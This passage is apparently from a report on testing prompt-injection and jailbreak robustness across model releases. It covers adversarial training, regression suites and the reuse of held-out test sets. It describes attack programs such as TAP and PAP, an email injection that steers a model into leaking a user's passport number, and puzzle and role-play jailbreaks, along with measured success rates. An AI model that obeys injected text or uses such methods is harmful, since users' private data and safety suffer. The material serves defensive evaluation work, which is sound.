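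People and programs also succeed on different scenarios. Nasr and colleagues tested their search program and human participants on the same 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, while each scenario had at least one participant who succeeded. This comparison favours the humans, because it pools the efforts of up to about 500 people and gives the program a single run of 800 queries per scenario. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

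The pooled result is still the relevant one for a public product, because anyone can attack it. OpenAI's comparison found the opposite, with the program doing far better than the people. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, scenarios, people and attacking programs were all different.

### Resisting old attacks and resisting the attacker

The claim "the retrained system resists our attacker" can mean that the system blocks the attacks the attacker found before retraining, or that the attacker fails when it starts over on the retrained system. A study of Gemini measured both.

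*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of attack programs against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In a typical scenario, the user has mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation and now asks for a summary of the latest email. The email contains an injection meant to make Gemini send the number to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains, so the same injection has to work across many conversations. Its success rate is the share of unseen conversations in which it works.

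Three programs write the injections. TAP grows a tree of variations and prunes the unpromising branches. Actor-Critic pairs a model that proposes injections with another that criticizes them. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that make success more likely. All three were very effective against the undefended Gemini 2.0, and an effective injection cost less than $10 to produce.

To harden Gemini 2.5, the researchers used a fourth program to turn the successful injections into thousands of varied ones. They added a warning to the model's prompt to get safe responses, kept those in which the model did what the user asked and ignored the injection, and fine-tuned the model on them. They also used reinforcement learning. The training included attacks through an email tool but none through a calendar tool.

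They first replayed 1,799 prompts with injections that they had optimized against Gemini 2.0, using tools absent from the training. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Then they let the attack programs start again on the new model:

| Attack program | Email: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
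| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the second test. They report an average reduction of about 47%, but this is a drop of 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%.

The average also fell by 47 points for each tool separately, but an attacker will use whichever program works best. By that measure, the success rate fell to 53.6% for email, which was in the training, and only to 94.6% for calendar, which was not. The averages don't show this 41-point difference, so on their own they suggest that the training carried over perfectly from one tool to the other. The comparison is limited because it covers only one tool of each kind and Gemini 2.5 differed from 2.0 in more than its safety training. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater general ability partly explains why the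 attacks in ordinary language remained so effective.

The study also used the same attack programs for training and testing. Its results therefore show how well the training carried over to new tools and new injections, but not how well it would work against an attacker using a different method. For this reason, Shi and colleagues call any protection against unknown attacks unquantifiable.

Protections outside the model can make up for some of this. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut the success rate of TAP's calendar attacks from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had held the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 without any adversarial training, so most of the protection came from the warning. However, the researchers think the warning probably overfits to their simple scenarios, in which the attacker needs the model to take only one extra action.

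A failed attack program is also ambiguous evidence about a defence. Shi and colleagues tried three attack programs against eight defences for Gemini 2.0. In eight of the 24 combinations, injections written for the undefended model worked better than those the program had adapted to the defence. They suspect that in these cases the defence gave the program poor feedback without making the model safe. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against a defence called Data Sentinel, the attacker's scores stayed low until midway through training and then rose rapidly, so the defence would have looked strong if they had stopped early.

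### How much of the attack space training covers

An attacker that is very good at breaking a system can still produce poor training data for defending it. He et al. trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning, collected its successful injections, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to resist them. Because the attacker was rewarded for success, it kept producing variations on an approach once it had found one that worked. Most of its injections followed two templates.

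The training reduced the average success rate across five families of attack held out of training from 33.3% to 19.6%. The rate for one of those families rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, but this increase of about 21 cases in 420 may be due to chance. A new genetic search still succeeded in 40% of cases, down from 57.5%. Thousands more injections in the same two templates would probably have added little.

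RETA, the method that He and colleagues propose, therefore also rewards the attacker for novelty. A language model describes the strategy behind each injection, and the system maintains a dictionary of 32 elements that recur in these strategies. A judge scores from 1 to 5 how well the dictionary explains each new injection, and the attacker earns a bonus of

1 − (score − 1)/4.

A fully explained strategy scores 0 and an entirely unfamiliar one scores 1. Every 50 training steps, the system relearns the 32 elements from an archive that includes the attacker's successful new strategies, so the attacker can't keep scoring well by repeating them.

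In a test over five phases, the researchers trained a new defender on the injections from each phase and attacked it with a family of injections it had not seen. With the bonus, that family's success rate fell from 50% to 20%. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The comparison isn't decisive, because the runs started 30 points apart and ended five points apart. Against the full method, the genetic search succeeded in only three of 40 cases, but the method also makes the agent reason about whether each action serves the user's request, so this result can't be credited to variety alone.

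How a developer uses the attacks matters too. Nasr and colleagues, who are sceptical of most defences, accept that one kind of adversarial training has produced real robustness in image classifiers. In that method, the attacker optimizes new attacks against the current weights throughout training instead of supplying a fixed list at the start. They say the robustness holds for the space of attacks searched during training. This is the best case for continuous hardening, and Chen and colleagues tested how far it extends.

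At each training step, an attack program made up to 240 injection attempts against the current version of a small Llama model, which then trained on the most promising one. The researchers tested the resulting model with three automated attackers not used in training: a genetic search, TAP, and PISmith, which trains its own attacker model. On average, these attackers succeeded 10.5% of the time against this model, compared with 89.6% against a model trained with Meta SecAlign's method.

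The injections also helped protect a model they had not targeted. Chen and colleagues used them to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which faced no live attacker during training. On AgentDojo, with up to 800 attempts per case, the search attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it in seven of 80 cases (8.8%), compared with 78.8% under Meta SecAlign's method. With only 80 cases, the true rate behind the 8.8% could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. The text-only training also protected the model against injections written on images, none of which worked in up to 1,600 attempts.

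Part of this success came from a change in the training objective. Meta SecAlign's method rewards secure responses but also penalizes the model for moving far from the undefended original, including on inputs with injections, where the original behaves badly. Chen and colleagues instead penalize it for differing from how the original would respond with the injection removed:

target response to (input + injection) = original model's response to (input alone).

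When the Qwen model was trained on the same injections with the old objective, the genetic search still succeeded against it in 60.9% of cases on another benchmark, compared with 13.3% with the new objective. A large gap can therefore come from how a developer trains the model as well as from the attacks the developer has collected.

These results show that training against one attacker can protect a model from others, so the developer's conclusion can be true, but they don't show that the inference is reliable in general. All three of the new attackers were programs built on language models, like the one in training, and the method assumes that the agent knows which text to distrust. Most of the remaining failures resembled social engineering, which human attackers have long practiced. Chen and colleagues don't consider prompt injection solved, although the average cost of a successful attack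 on their model rose about sixfold, to $34.90.

### Withholding attacks from training

A developer can estimate the gap by keeping some attacks out of training and testing on them later. The result depends on what it withholds:

| Study | New in the test | Shared with training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *TRACER* | Tasks and wording | Attack families |
| Shi and colleagues | Some tools, conversations and private data | Attack programs |
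| Chen and colleagues | Tasks and attack programs | Language models as attackers |

Withholding individual attacks at random is the least informative choice, because near-copies of them will remain in the training set. Withholding a whole family is better. Some defences pass this test easily. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks, rejected 96–98% of attacks on average when trained on only one of three families, about as many as when trained on all three. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract an agent's system prompt. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks from the missing family.

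Overfitting is therefore not inevitable. But the developer still knows about the withheld attack family, and the families a developer knows about may have much in common. Passing the test shows that the defence has learned something these families share. An attacker who studies the defence will look for an attack without that feature.

Withholding a family of attacks also leaves the agent untrained on a known attack, and developers won't want to release such an agent. They can avoid this by training two copies, one on everything for release and one with a family left out for measurement. Testing the second copy shows how well the training method generalizes, but not exactly how the released weights behave. A developer that retrains often could leave out a different family each time, which would take one extra training run per release.

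A second red team needs to test the released system itself, and its attacks must never reach the people or programs that train the system. The team should use different methods from the first, and ideally include people if the first is automated. It should know how the defences work, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for human testers, because real attackers may find out. It should also attack the previous version with the same budget and grader, so that the developer can tell whether a higher success rate comes from a more skilful team or a less robust system.

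Testing without the defence is especially important when the attackers are human. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, participants attacked the same task with and without Spotlighting, a defence that uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 43.7% with it. It is more likely that different people took part in the two challenges, or that participants tried harder in one of them, than that the markers made the model that much weaker.

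The second team also needs enough scenarios. Suppose each team writes 100 independent scenarios, and the agent fails in 5% of the first team's and 15% of the second's. The measured gap is ten points, with a 95% margin of error of about eight, so the true gap could be anywhere from about two points to about eighteen.

Outside contests can serve as a second red team, but only for a while. Dziemian and colleagues share the successful attacks with the companies whose models those attacks broke, so a company can train on one round's attacks before the next begins. Each round still produces new attacks, but if the same participants return with the same favourite strategies, they gradually become part of the first red team, whose attacks the model is trained to resist.

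If the second team never shared its attacks, users would stay exposed to ones the developer could defend against. The workable compromise is to record the team's success rate on the released version first, then give the developer the dangerous attacks to fix. Those attacks can no longer be used to measure the gap in later versions, so the team has to find new ones. The developer should also change some of the team's members and methods before the model is overfitted to their habits.

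## Old attacks that work again after an update

Retraining an agent against one attack can weaken its resistance to another that it used to block. Such regressions are convenient for attackers, because anyone who kept a copy of the old attack can try it again after each update.

### Counting gains and losses

Suppose version 1 of an agent blocks 95 of 100 stored attacks and version 2 blocks 97. The average has improved by two percentage points. But version 2 has fixed all five of the earlier failures and lost three earlier successes:

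| | Version 2 blocks | Version 2 fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1 blocks | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| Version 1 fails | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 97 | 3 | 100 |

Researchers who study model updates use the term negative flip for an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip goes the other way. The negative flip rate here is 3 in 100, or 3%, and the attack success rate changes by

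negative flip rate − positive flip rate = 3% − 5% = −2 percentage points.

The average shows only this difference, so it would be the same if version 2 had blocked two more attacks and still blocked every attack that version 1 did. A developer who promises that blocked attacks stay blocked should also report the share of attacks blocked by version 1 that version 2 no longer blocks, which is 3 in 95, or 3.2%.

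It also matters which attacks work again. If the three that returned are rewordings of one injection that makes the agent transfer money, version 2 has reintroduced a serious vulnerability. Blocking five attacks that made the agent answer in the wrong language would not make up for that.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, found this pattern in a related field, the security of code that models write. They tested 32 models from seven families on 119 programming tasks, with 100 programs per task. In every family, the newest generation wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest did. But the newest proprietary models made some memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided. The researchers recommend that vendors compare each version with its predecessor by type of weakness. Comparing versions by type of attack would be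 good practice too.

### Ruling out other explanations

Three negative flips out of 100 attacks don't prove a regression, because a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose 90 of the attacks never work on version 1 and the other ten each work half the time. One run of version 1 would record about five successful attacks, and a second run of the same version would show, on average, 2.5 negative flips and 2.5 positive ones. The overall improvement in the example could also be due to chance. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, eight flips would split at least as unevenly as five to three about 73% of the time.

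The developer should therefore run the three attacks that appear to work again several more times on both versions. If one of them succeeds in none of 20 new attempts on version 1 and six of 20 on version 2, chance is a poor explanation, because two equally resistant versions would show a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The attempts have to be new because these attacks were chosen for their bad results in the original run.

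Counting the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeds makes it more likely that a scenario's result will change by chance. When Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 in a computer-use test, the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from seven to eight. In the additional scenario, all 200 attempts had failed without the safeguards, and one of 200 succeeded with them.

A revised test can also produce an apparent regression. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of malicious requests in its coding agent. Anthropic then updated the evaluation, which lowered Opus 4.8's rate to 89.42% in the July card for Opus 5. Opus 5 refused 89.00% on the same test, so the two models are almost level, although comparing Opus 5 with the May figure would suggest a loss of six points.

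A new attack sometimes exposes a weakness that the model already had before the update. To find out, testers have to run the new attack on the old version too. For Opus 4.8's coding tests, Anthropic worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger attacker, so it also ran that attacker on Opus 4.7 and told readers not to compare the results with those in earlier system cards.

A developer may also accept a regression on purpose. An agent that treats too many harmless pages as attacks is annoying to use, and making it less suspicious may let some old attacks work again. This is still a regression, but readers can judge the decision only if they know how many false alarms the change prevented.

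For a simple filter, the pattern of flips can help identify such a trade. If a filter blocks everything above a certain suspicion score, raising that threshold can only produce negative flips among attacks, since the stricter setting already blocked everything that the looser one does. A mixture of gains and losses means that something besides the threshold has changed. (Developers make the opposite trade too. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.)

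### How an update can undo a defence

Fine-tuning on new attacks can overwrite what a model learned from old ones. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can turn into a cycle. An agent learns to resist the attacker's current pattern and forgets how to resist an earlier one. The attacker then returns to the earlier pattern, and the agent has to relearn the defence. Every round can look like progress if the developer tests the agent only against the latest attacker.

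A change in the mix of training data can cause forgetting even without new attacks. If a developer adds many examples of long office tasks, examples of hidden instructions become a smaller share of the training data. Examples that train the agent to stop interrupting harmless work may also train it to trust text it used to treat as suspicious.

New abilities can also make a model vulnerable to old attacks. Some jailbreaks disguise a harmful request as a puzzle, for example by reversing the order of its words and asking the model to decode it as part of a programming task. If the model can't solve the puzzle, it gives a useless answer and the attack fails. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones for this reason. Users therefore lose protection when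 a more capable model replaces one that couldn't solve the puzzle, even though the old model had no actual defence against the attack.

Developers also replace the base model from time to time, and fixes that exist only in the old weights don't carry over, so the developer must have kept the old attacks and must train the new model on them. Fixes outside the weights reach only some users. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, which the company largely addressed by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chatbot. Customers who call the model directly with their own system prompt don't get that fix.

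Developers can have good reasons to remove old safeguards. Anthropic's coding agent used to add a reminder to the files it read, telling the model to consider whether their contents were malicious. Anthropic removed the reminder after concluding that it no longer gave any of the company's models a measurable security benefit. A later model might need the reminder again, and someone would have to notice this before restoring it.

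An updated system may still use an older model. When certain classifiers flag a request to Opus 5, the system passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this combination scored slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some alignment measures, but judged it safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable. An attacker might therefore still be able to exploit a weakness in Opus 4.8 that Anthropic has fixed in Opus 5.

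### From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5

Anthropic's system cards document a regression and a recovery within one year. Opus 4.8 replaced Opus 4.7 on 28 May 2026, and Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Anthropic attacked all three with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts at each scenario. In the coding tests, the model worked as a programming agent. In the computer-use tests, it operated a graphical interface directly. These are the results without safeguards and with "thinking" (written reasoning before the model acts) turned on:

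| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding: successful attempts | 2.34% | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Coding: scenarios broken | 24 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use: successful attempts | 0.46% | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Computer use: test cases broken | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

In coding, the success rate per attempt tripled from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but the number of broken scenarios fell from 24 to 23. Attacks had become easier to repeat. In a typical broken scenario, about 8 of the 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7 and about 24 against Opus 4.8. The totals don't show how many of the 23 scenarios broken on Opus 4.8 were ones that Opus 4.7 had withstood. There could be anywhere from 0 to 16.

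The attack success rate for computer use rose about fifteenfold from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but it was measured on only 14 test cases. The percentages correspond to 13 successful attacks in 2,800 attempts for Opus 4.7, 200 for Opus 4.8 and 15 for Opus 5. Each test case was attempted 200 times, so a single case in which every attack succeeded would also produce 200 successes. Attacks succeeded at least once in seven cases, so the successes didn't all come from one, but one or two cases could account for nearly all of the increase.

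The number of broken test cases rose from one on Opus 4.7 to seven on Opus 4.8. The card doesn't list results for each case, and they affect how likely it is that the increase was chance. If the case that broke on Opus 4.7 also broke on Opus 4.8, six more cases broke and none were fixed. Six changes would all go the same way by chance only about 3% of the time. If that case didn't break on Opus 4.8, seven cases newly broke and one was fixed, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

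Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 on other tests. On Gray Swan's older benchmark of 19 tool-use scenarios, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 6.0% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 9.6% against Opus 4.8. With thinking turned off, the rates were 4.8% and 14.4%. Gray Swan also ran a one-week contest in which skilled people attacked the models directly without knowing which was which, and Opus 4.8 was again less resistant. The newer model did better only in the browser tests.

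Neither attacker used in these tests had been tuned to Opus 4.8. Gray Swan trained the coding attacker on the same 40 scenarios, but against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, and Anthropic reused the computer-use attacker from its Opus 4.7 card. This makes Opus 4.8's higher failure rates more convincing evidence of a regression, but it weakens the evidence that Opus 5 recovered, because Opus 5's low rates may partly reflect outdated attackers. Shade had become outdated before, and could find no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models until Gray Swan retrained it for the coding tests. When the Opus 5 card came out, Anthropic was still preparing a contest in which people would attack that model directly.

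Anthropic acknowledged "a slight regression" in coding with safeguards turned on, and said that Opus 4.8 offered a better balance between resistance and false positives. That may be true, but Anthropic's prompt injection results don't include false-positive rates, so a customer can't tell what benefit came with the extra risk. "Slight" also understates the change, since the attack success rate in coding with safeguards rose from 0.43% to 2.09% per attempt, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 10 to 15.

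The card's summary adds that safeguards close the gap between the two models in practice. The browser results support this, but in the computer-use tests with safeguards on, attacks succeeded in 0.61% of attempts against Opus 4.7 and 5.11% against Opus 4.8, and the number of broken test cases rose from two to eight.

When the harmful request came from the user, the results were mixed. Opus 4.8 refused more malicious coding requests than Opus 4.7 (95.1%, up from 91.2%) but fewer malicious computer-use tasks (81.7%, down from 89.3%). Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 tended to start computer-use tasks without considering their purpose. Opus 5 refused 93.8% of the computer-use tasks. A customer who installed each model on its release day would have spent eight weeks using Opus 4.8, the weakest of the three at refusing malicious computer-use tasks and in both Shade tests.

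### Point releases and the longer trend

A minor version update can also introduce a regression. Franco (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the same 7,826 harmful requests in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. An attacker model disguised each request using two methods, TAP and PAP. TAP is the tree search that Google DeepMind used on Gemini. PAP rewrites the request once with a persuasive framing, such as an appeal to authority, without feedback from the target. A response counted as a jailbreak if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

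| Successful jailbreaks | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both methods | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP, answered prompts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, answered prompts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Opus 4.8 belongs to a different line of models, so the relevant comparison for regression is between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Part of the increase in harmful responses comes from Fable 5.1 answering more often. It gave some response to 76.4% of the prompts, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5, and an empty response can't be harmful. Among prompts that the models answered, the gap under TAP shrinks to about two points, but under PAP, Fable 5.1 still fails almost fourteen times as often.

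The comparison has a serious weakness, because Franco changed the attacker model between the two rounds. Qwen3-32B attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while the newer Qwen3.8-27B attacked Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised the success rate by a similar amount under both methods. A stronger attacker also could not explain why TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% to 5.49%.

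The child-safety result is good evidence that the newer attacker doesn't account for the whole gap. The argument about the two methods is weaker. PAP depends entirely on how well the attacker writes one prompt, whereas TAP can improve a poor prompt by trying again, so a better attacker could plausibly help PAP much more. Franco accepts that the size of the gap is uncertain and that testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle the question, but has not run that test.

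Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 whether Franco required one judge or all five to call a response harmful. The comparison between Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 depends more on how many judges must agree, and Opus 4.8 did worse if one or two were enough.

Anthropic's own tests, which didn't depend on Franco's attackers, lend the finding some support. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* points out that resistance to indirect prompt injection improved in the 5.1 release. "Version 5.1 is safer" would therefore be true for indirect prompt injection and probably false for single harmful requests. Anthropic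 has since replaced version 5.1 with 5.2, and Franco's rates can't be assumed to apply to the new version.

Franco measured whether old attack methods had become more effective, rather than whether old prompts worked again, since TAP and PAP wrote new prompts for each round. Fixed tricks, such as encoding a request or asking the model to play an unrestricted character, would have tested more directly whether old attacks had returned, but Franco did not try them on Fable 5.1. They succeeded in only 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 of 46,956 on Fable 5.

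Over a longer period, old jailbreaks do seem to become less effective. Huang and colleagues used two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-4o-mini, to help write attack prompts, then ran the prompts on successive Llama and GPT models. Success rates generally fell with newer models, most clearly within a single family. Their grader counted an attack as successful only if the response fully answered the harmful question, so a change in how often models open with an apology would not alone explain the decline.

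This is close to a replay of old attacks across several model generations, and the average result favours the developers. It is weaker evidence about attackers who adapt to the newest model, because the prompts came from older models. Santos de Moura and colleagues also cite earlier research in which updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen models did not consistently improve their resistance to adversarial inputs.

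These findings are compatible because resistance can improve over several years and still get worse in a single release. A customer deciding whether to install an update needs to know about that particular release. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra fit the long-term improvement: Astra had lower failure rates than GPT-5.6 Sol in both OpenAI's and Gray Swan's tests of indirect injection. But these are overall rates, which would be much the same if a few attacks that Sol blocked had succeeded against Astra.

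### Keeping old attacks blocked

Developers have replayed old attacks for years. For Llama 2, an open model from 2023, Meta tried the successful prompts from earlier rounds of red-teaming on each new candidate model, and reported that the new model rejected 90% of them on average. Meta also reported that the number of successful prompts a red-teamer could find per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the smallest model over several rounds.

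About a tenth of the old prompts therefore still worked. That figure includes both prompts that Meta had never blocked and prompts that it had blocked but that later worked again. Only the second group are regressions. To tell the two apart, a developer has to record whether each attack worked against each version.

A regression suite is a stored collection of such attacks that the developer runs on each candidate before release. Software developers do the same with old bugs, but a program that passes a test once will usually pass it again, whereas a model may not. If an update makes a blocked attack work 5% of the time, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of revealing it, and about 60 have a 95% chance. A suite of 1,000 attacks would then need 60,000 runs per candidate. A developer could save money by running each attack a few times and repeating only those that succeed, but this would miss some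 rare failures.

Replaying the exact text of old attacks is also a weak test of a hardened model, as Google DeepMind found when it restarted its attack programs on Gemini 2.5. A good test suite should therefore store the programs and strategies behind those attacks as well as the text, so that testers can generate new versions.

A regression suite detects forgetting but doesn't prevent it. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent it with ARLAS, a method that trains an attacker and a web agent together. The attacker is rewarded when the agent leaks private information about its user, and the agent is rewarded when it completes its task without a leak. After each round of training, the method saves a copy of the attacker. The newest agent then trains against attackers drawn at random from all the saved copies, which keeps old attacks in its training. The newest attacker trains only against the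 newest agent, so it isn't rewarded for tricks that work only on outdated agents.

The researchers tested agents and attackers from several stages of training against each other. Against any given attacker, later agents leaked information less often than earlier ones, so they showed no sign of forgetting how to resist old attacks. On web tasks not used in training, the final agent was also safer than an agent trained against only the latest attacker at each stage.

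The results on AgentDojo, a benchmark the agents had not trained on, were less decisive. For agents built on the open model Gemma 3 12B, the attack success rates were:

| Training | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 6.3% |
| ARLAS, against all earlier attackers | 5.4% |
| ARLAS, against the latest attacker only | 6.6% |
| SPAG, an older method adapted for comparison | 5.4% |

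Wang and colleagues conclude that training against earlier attackers is critical. The first three rows support this, but SPAG, which also trains the agent against only the latest attacker, did just as well. SPAG uses a different training objective too, so its result doesn't refute their explanation, but it shows that an agent can do as well on this benchmark without training against earlier attackers. The gains were also small. With Qwen3 14B, which already resisted most of these attacks, ARLAS reduced the attack success rate from 1.6% to 1.4%.

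The method would also need changes to work in a loop that runs for years. ARLAS picks each saved attacker equally often, so after 52 weekly rounds each would supply less than 2% of the agent's practice. A developer could drop attackers that no longer succeed, but the agent might then forget how to resist their attacks. It would be safer to keep those attackers in the regression suite and return them to training when one of their attacks starts to work again.

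## Frozen evaluation sets and how to renew them

A regression suite is one kind of frozen evaluation set, a test whose contents stay fixed so that testers can compare successive versions of a system. Because the test is the same each time, any change in score must come from the system or from chance. But attackers keep changing their methods, so a frozen set gradually becomes a poorer guide to what the system will face.

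### What to freeze

A developer can freeze four parts of a test: the attack texts, the scenarios (each with its task, tools and forbidden action), the attacker program that writes the texts, and the judge that decides whether an attack worked. The choice determines what a worse score means:

| Fixed | Free to change | What a higher failure rate means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts, scenarios, judge | Nothing | The new version is more vulnerable to these texts |
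| Scenarios, attacker program, judge | Texts | This attacker finds the new version easier to break |
| Scenarios, judge | Texts and attackers | The version is weaker, the attackers are better, or both |

If the judge changes too, the rate can move even when the model and the attacks don't, as happened with Perspective API.

A bad score on a frozen set supports a firmer conclusion than a good one because it can reveal a regression. A good score shows that the stored attacks fail, but it is very weak evidence that attacks nobody has written yet would also fail.

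Anthropic's coding test shows how much a frozen attacker can miss. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a version of the Shade attacker trained against older Claude models succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. A stronger Shade, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios, with at least one success in each. Anthropic considers the new attacker's advantages unrealistic, partly because it practises on the scenarios it is tested on. But the old attacker also practised on its test scenarios, so that practice can't explain the gap.

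The system being tested can change even when the test is frozen. In July, the old attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5. By September, Anthropic was running the test with its blocking classifiers on, and they sent 57% of the requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

### How a set wears out when nobody trains on it

Keeping a test out of training doesn't fully protect it, because developers also use its results to choose between versions. Suppose a developer has 20 candidates for the next release, and each would fail in 10% of all possible scenarios. The developer tests them on the same 200 scenarios and releases the one with the lowest failure rate. If the candidates' results are independent, the winner will typically fail in about 6% of those scenarios. On 200 fresh scenarios, it would typically fail in about 10%.

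No candidate has seen the test, but the developer has picked the one that scored best on it, and luck contributed to that score. The effect of luck is smaller if the candidates fail in mostly the same scenarios, because their scores then differ less by chance. It can build up over several releases, because each chosen candidate becomes the starting point for the next round.

### The mathematics of repeated use

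Suppose a test has *n* scenarios that are independent draws from the population of interest. For *k* versions that the developer fixed before seeing any scores, there is at least a 95% chance that every measured failure rate is within

√(ln(40*k*) / (2*n*))

of the true rate. The number of versions matters little here, because it appears inside a logarithm. With 1,000 scenarios, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one version and only 7.3 for a thousand.

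This guarantee fails once the developer uses earlier scores to decide what to test next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a simple attack on public leaderboards that exploits this reuse of scores. To apply it to filters that sort 1,000 prompts into attacks and harmless text, someone would submit 1,000 filters that guess at random, keep the roughly 500 that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. The combined filter would get about 71% of the test prompts right but do no better than chance on any others. The error from this kind of reuse grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*), much faster than a logarithm.

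One remedy is to limit how much each answer reveals. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose this in *The reusable holdout*. A program called Thresholdout guards the sealed set, while the developer has free use of an open one. For each version, the program compares the scores on the two sets:

1. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the score on the open set, which the developer already knew.
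2. If they differ by more, it returns the sealed score with some random noise added, and deducts one unit from a budget *B*.
3. When the budget runs out, the developer has to replace the sealed set.

Answering *m* questions with an error of at most τ requires a sealed set whose size grows roughly in proportion to √*B* · ln(*m*) / τ². Doubling the number of scenarios therefore allows about four times the budget *B*. In one of their experiments, the correct labels were assigned at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. By repeatedly consulting an ordinary held-out set, an analyst could build a classifier that scored about 63% on it. When the analyst consulted the set through Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

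A hardening team's open set should consist of attacks that are also kept out of training. If the team used attacks from training instead, the retrained agent would nearly always do much better on them than on the sealed attacks, and every question would use up a unit of budget.

The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt propose for leaderboards, is simpler. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by at least a step η, and otherwise repeats the previous best. A developer who makes a tiny change learns nothing from a tiny change in the score. For *k* versions, each of which the developer may design after seeing the earlier reports, the chance that the reported best score is wrong by more than ε + η is at most

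exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) · ln(4*k*/η) + 1).

With the best choice of η, the error shrinks roughly with the cube root of *n*, whereas for a single version it shrinks with the square root. For 50 versions, these are the largest errors consistent with 95% confidence, in percentage points:

| Scenarios | One version | 50 versions fixed in advance | 50 versions chosen as scores come in, using the Ladder |
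| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 129 | 12 | 17 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 15 |

The first row is for a test set the size of Anthropic's browser test. At that size, the guarantee is only "within 65 percentage points", which is useless as protection against repeated use. But these are worst-case figures that allow for a developer trying to exploit the test, and the error from ordinary reuse could be much smaller.

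### The ImageNet retest

Image recognition offers the best evidence on how much a test set's reliability declines with ordinary use. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and for years researchers chose between models by their accuracy on the same 50,000 test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on it.

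Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test than on the old one, but Recht and colleagues found no sign that reuse of the old test had caused the drop. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. If researchers had been fitting their models to quirks of the old test, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most reuse. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each percentage point that a model had gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

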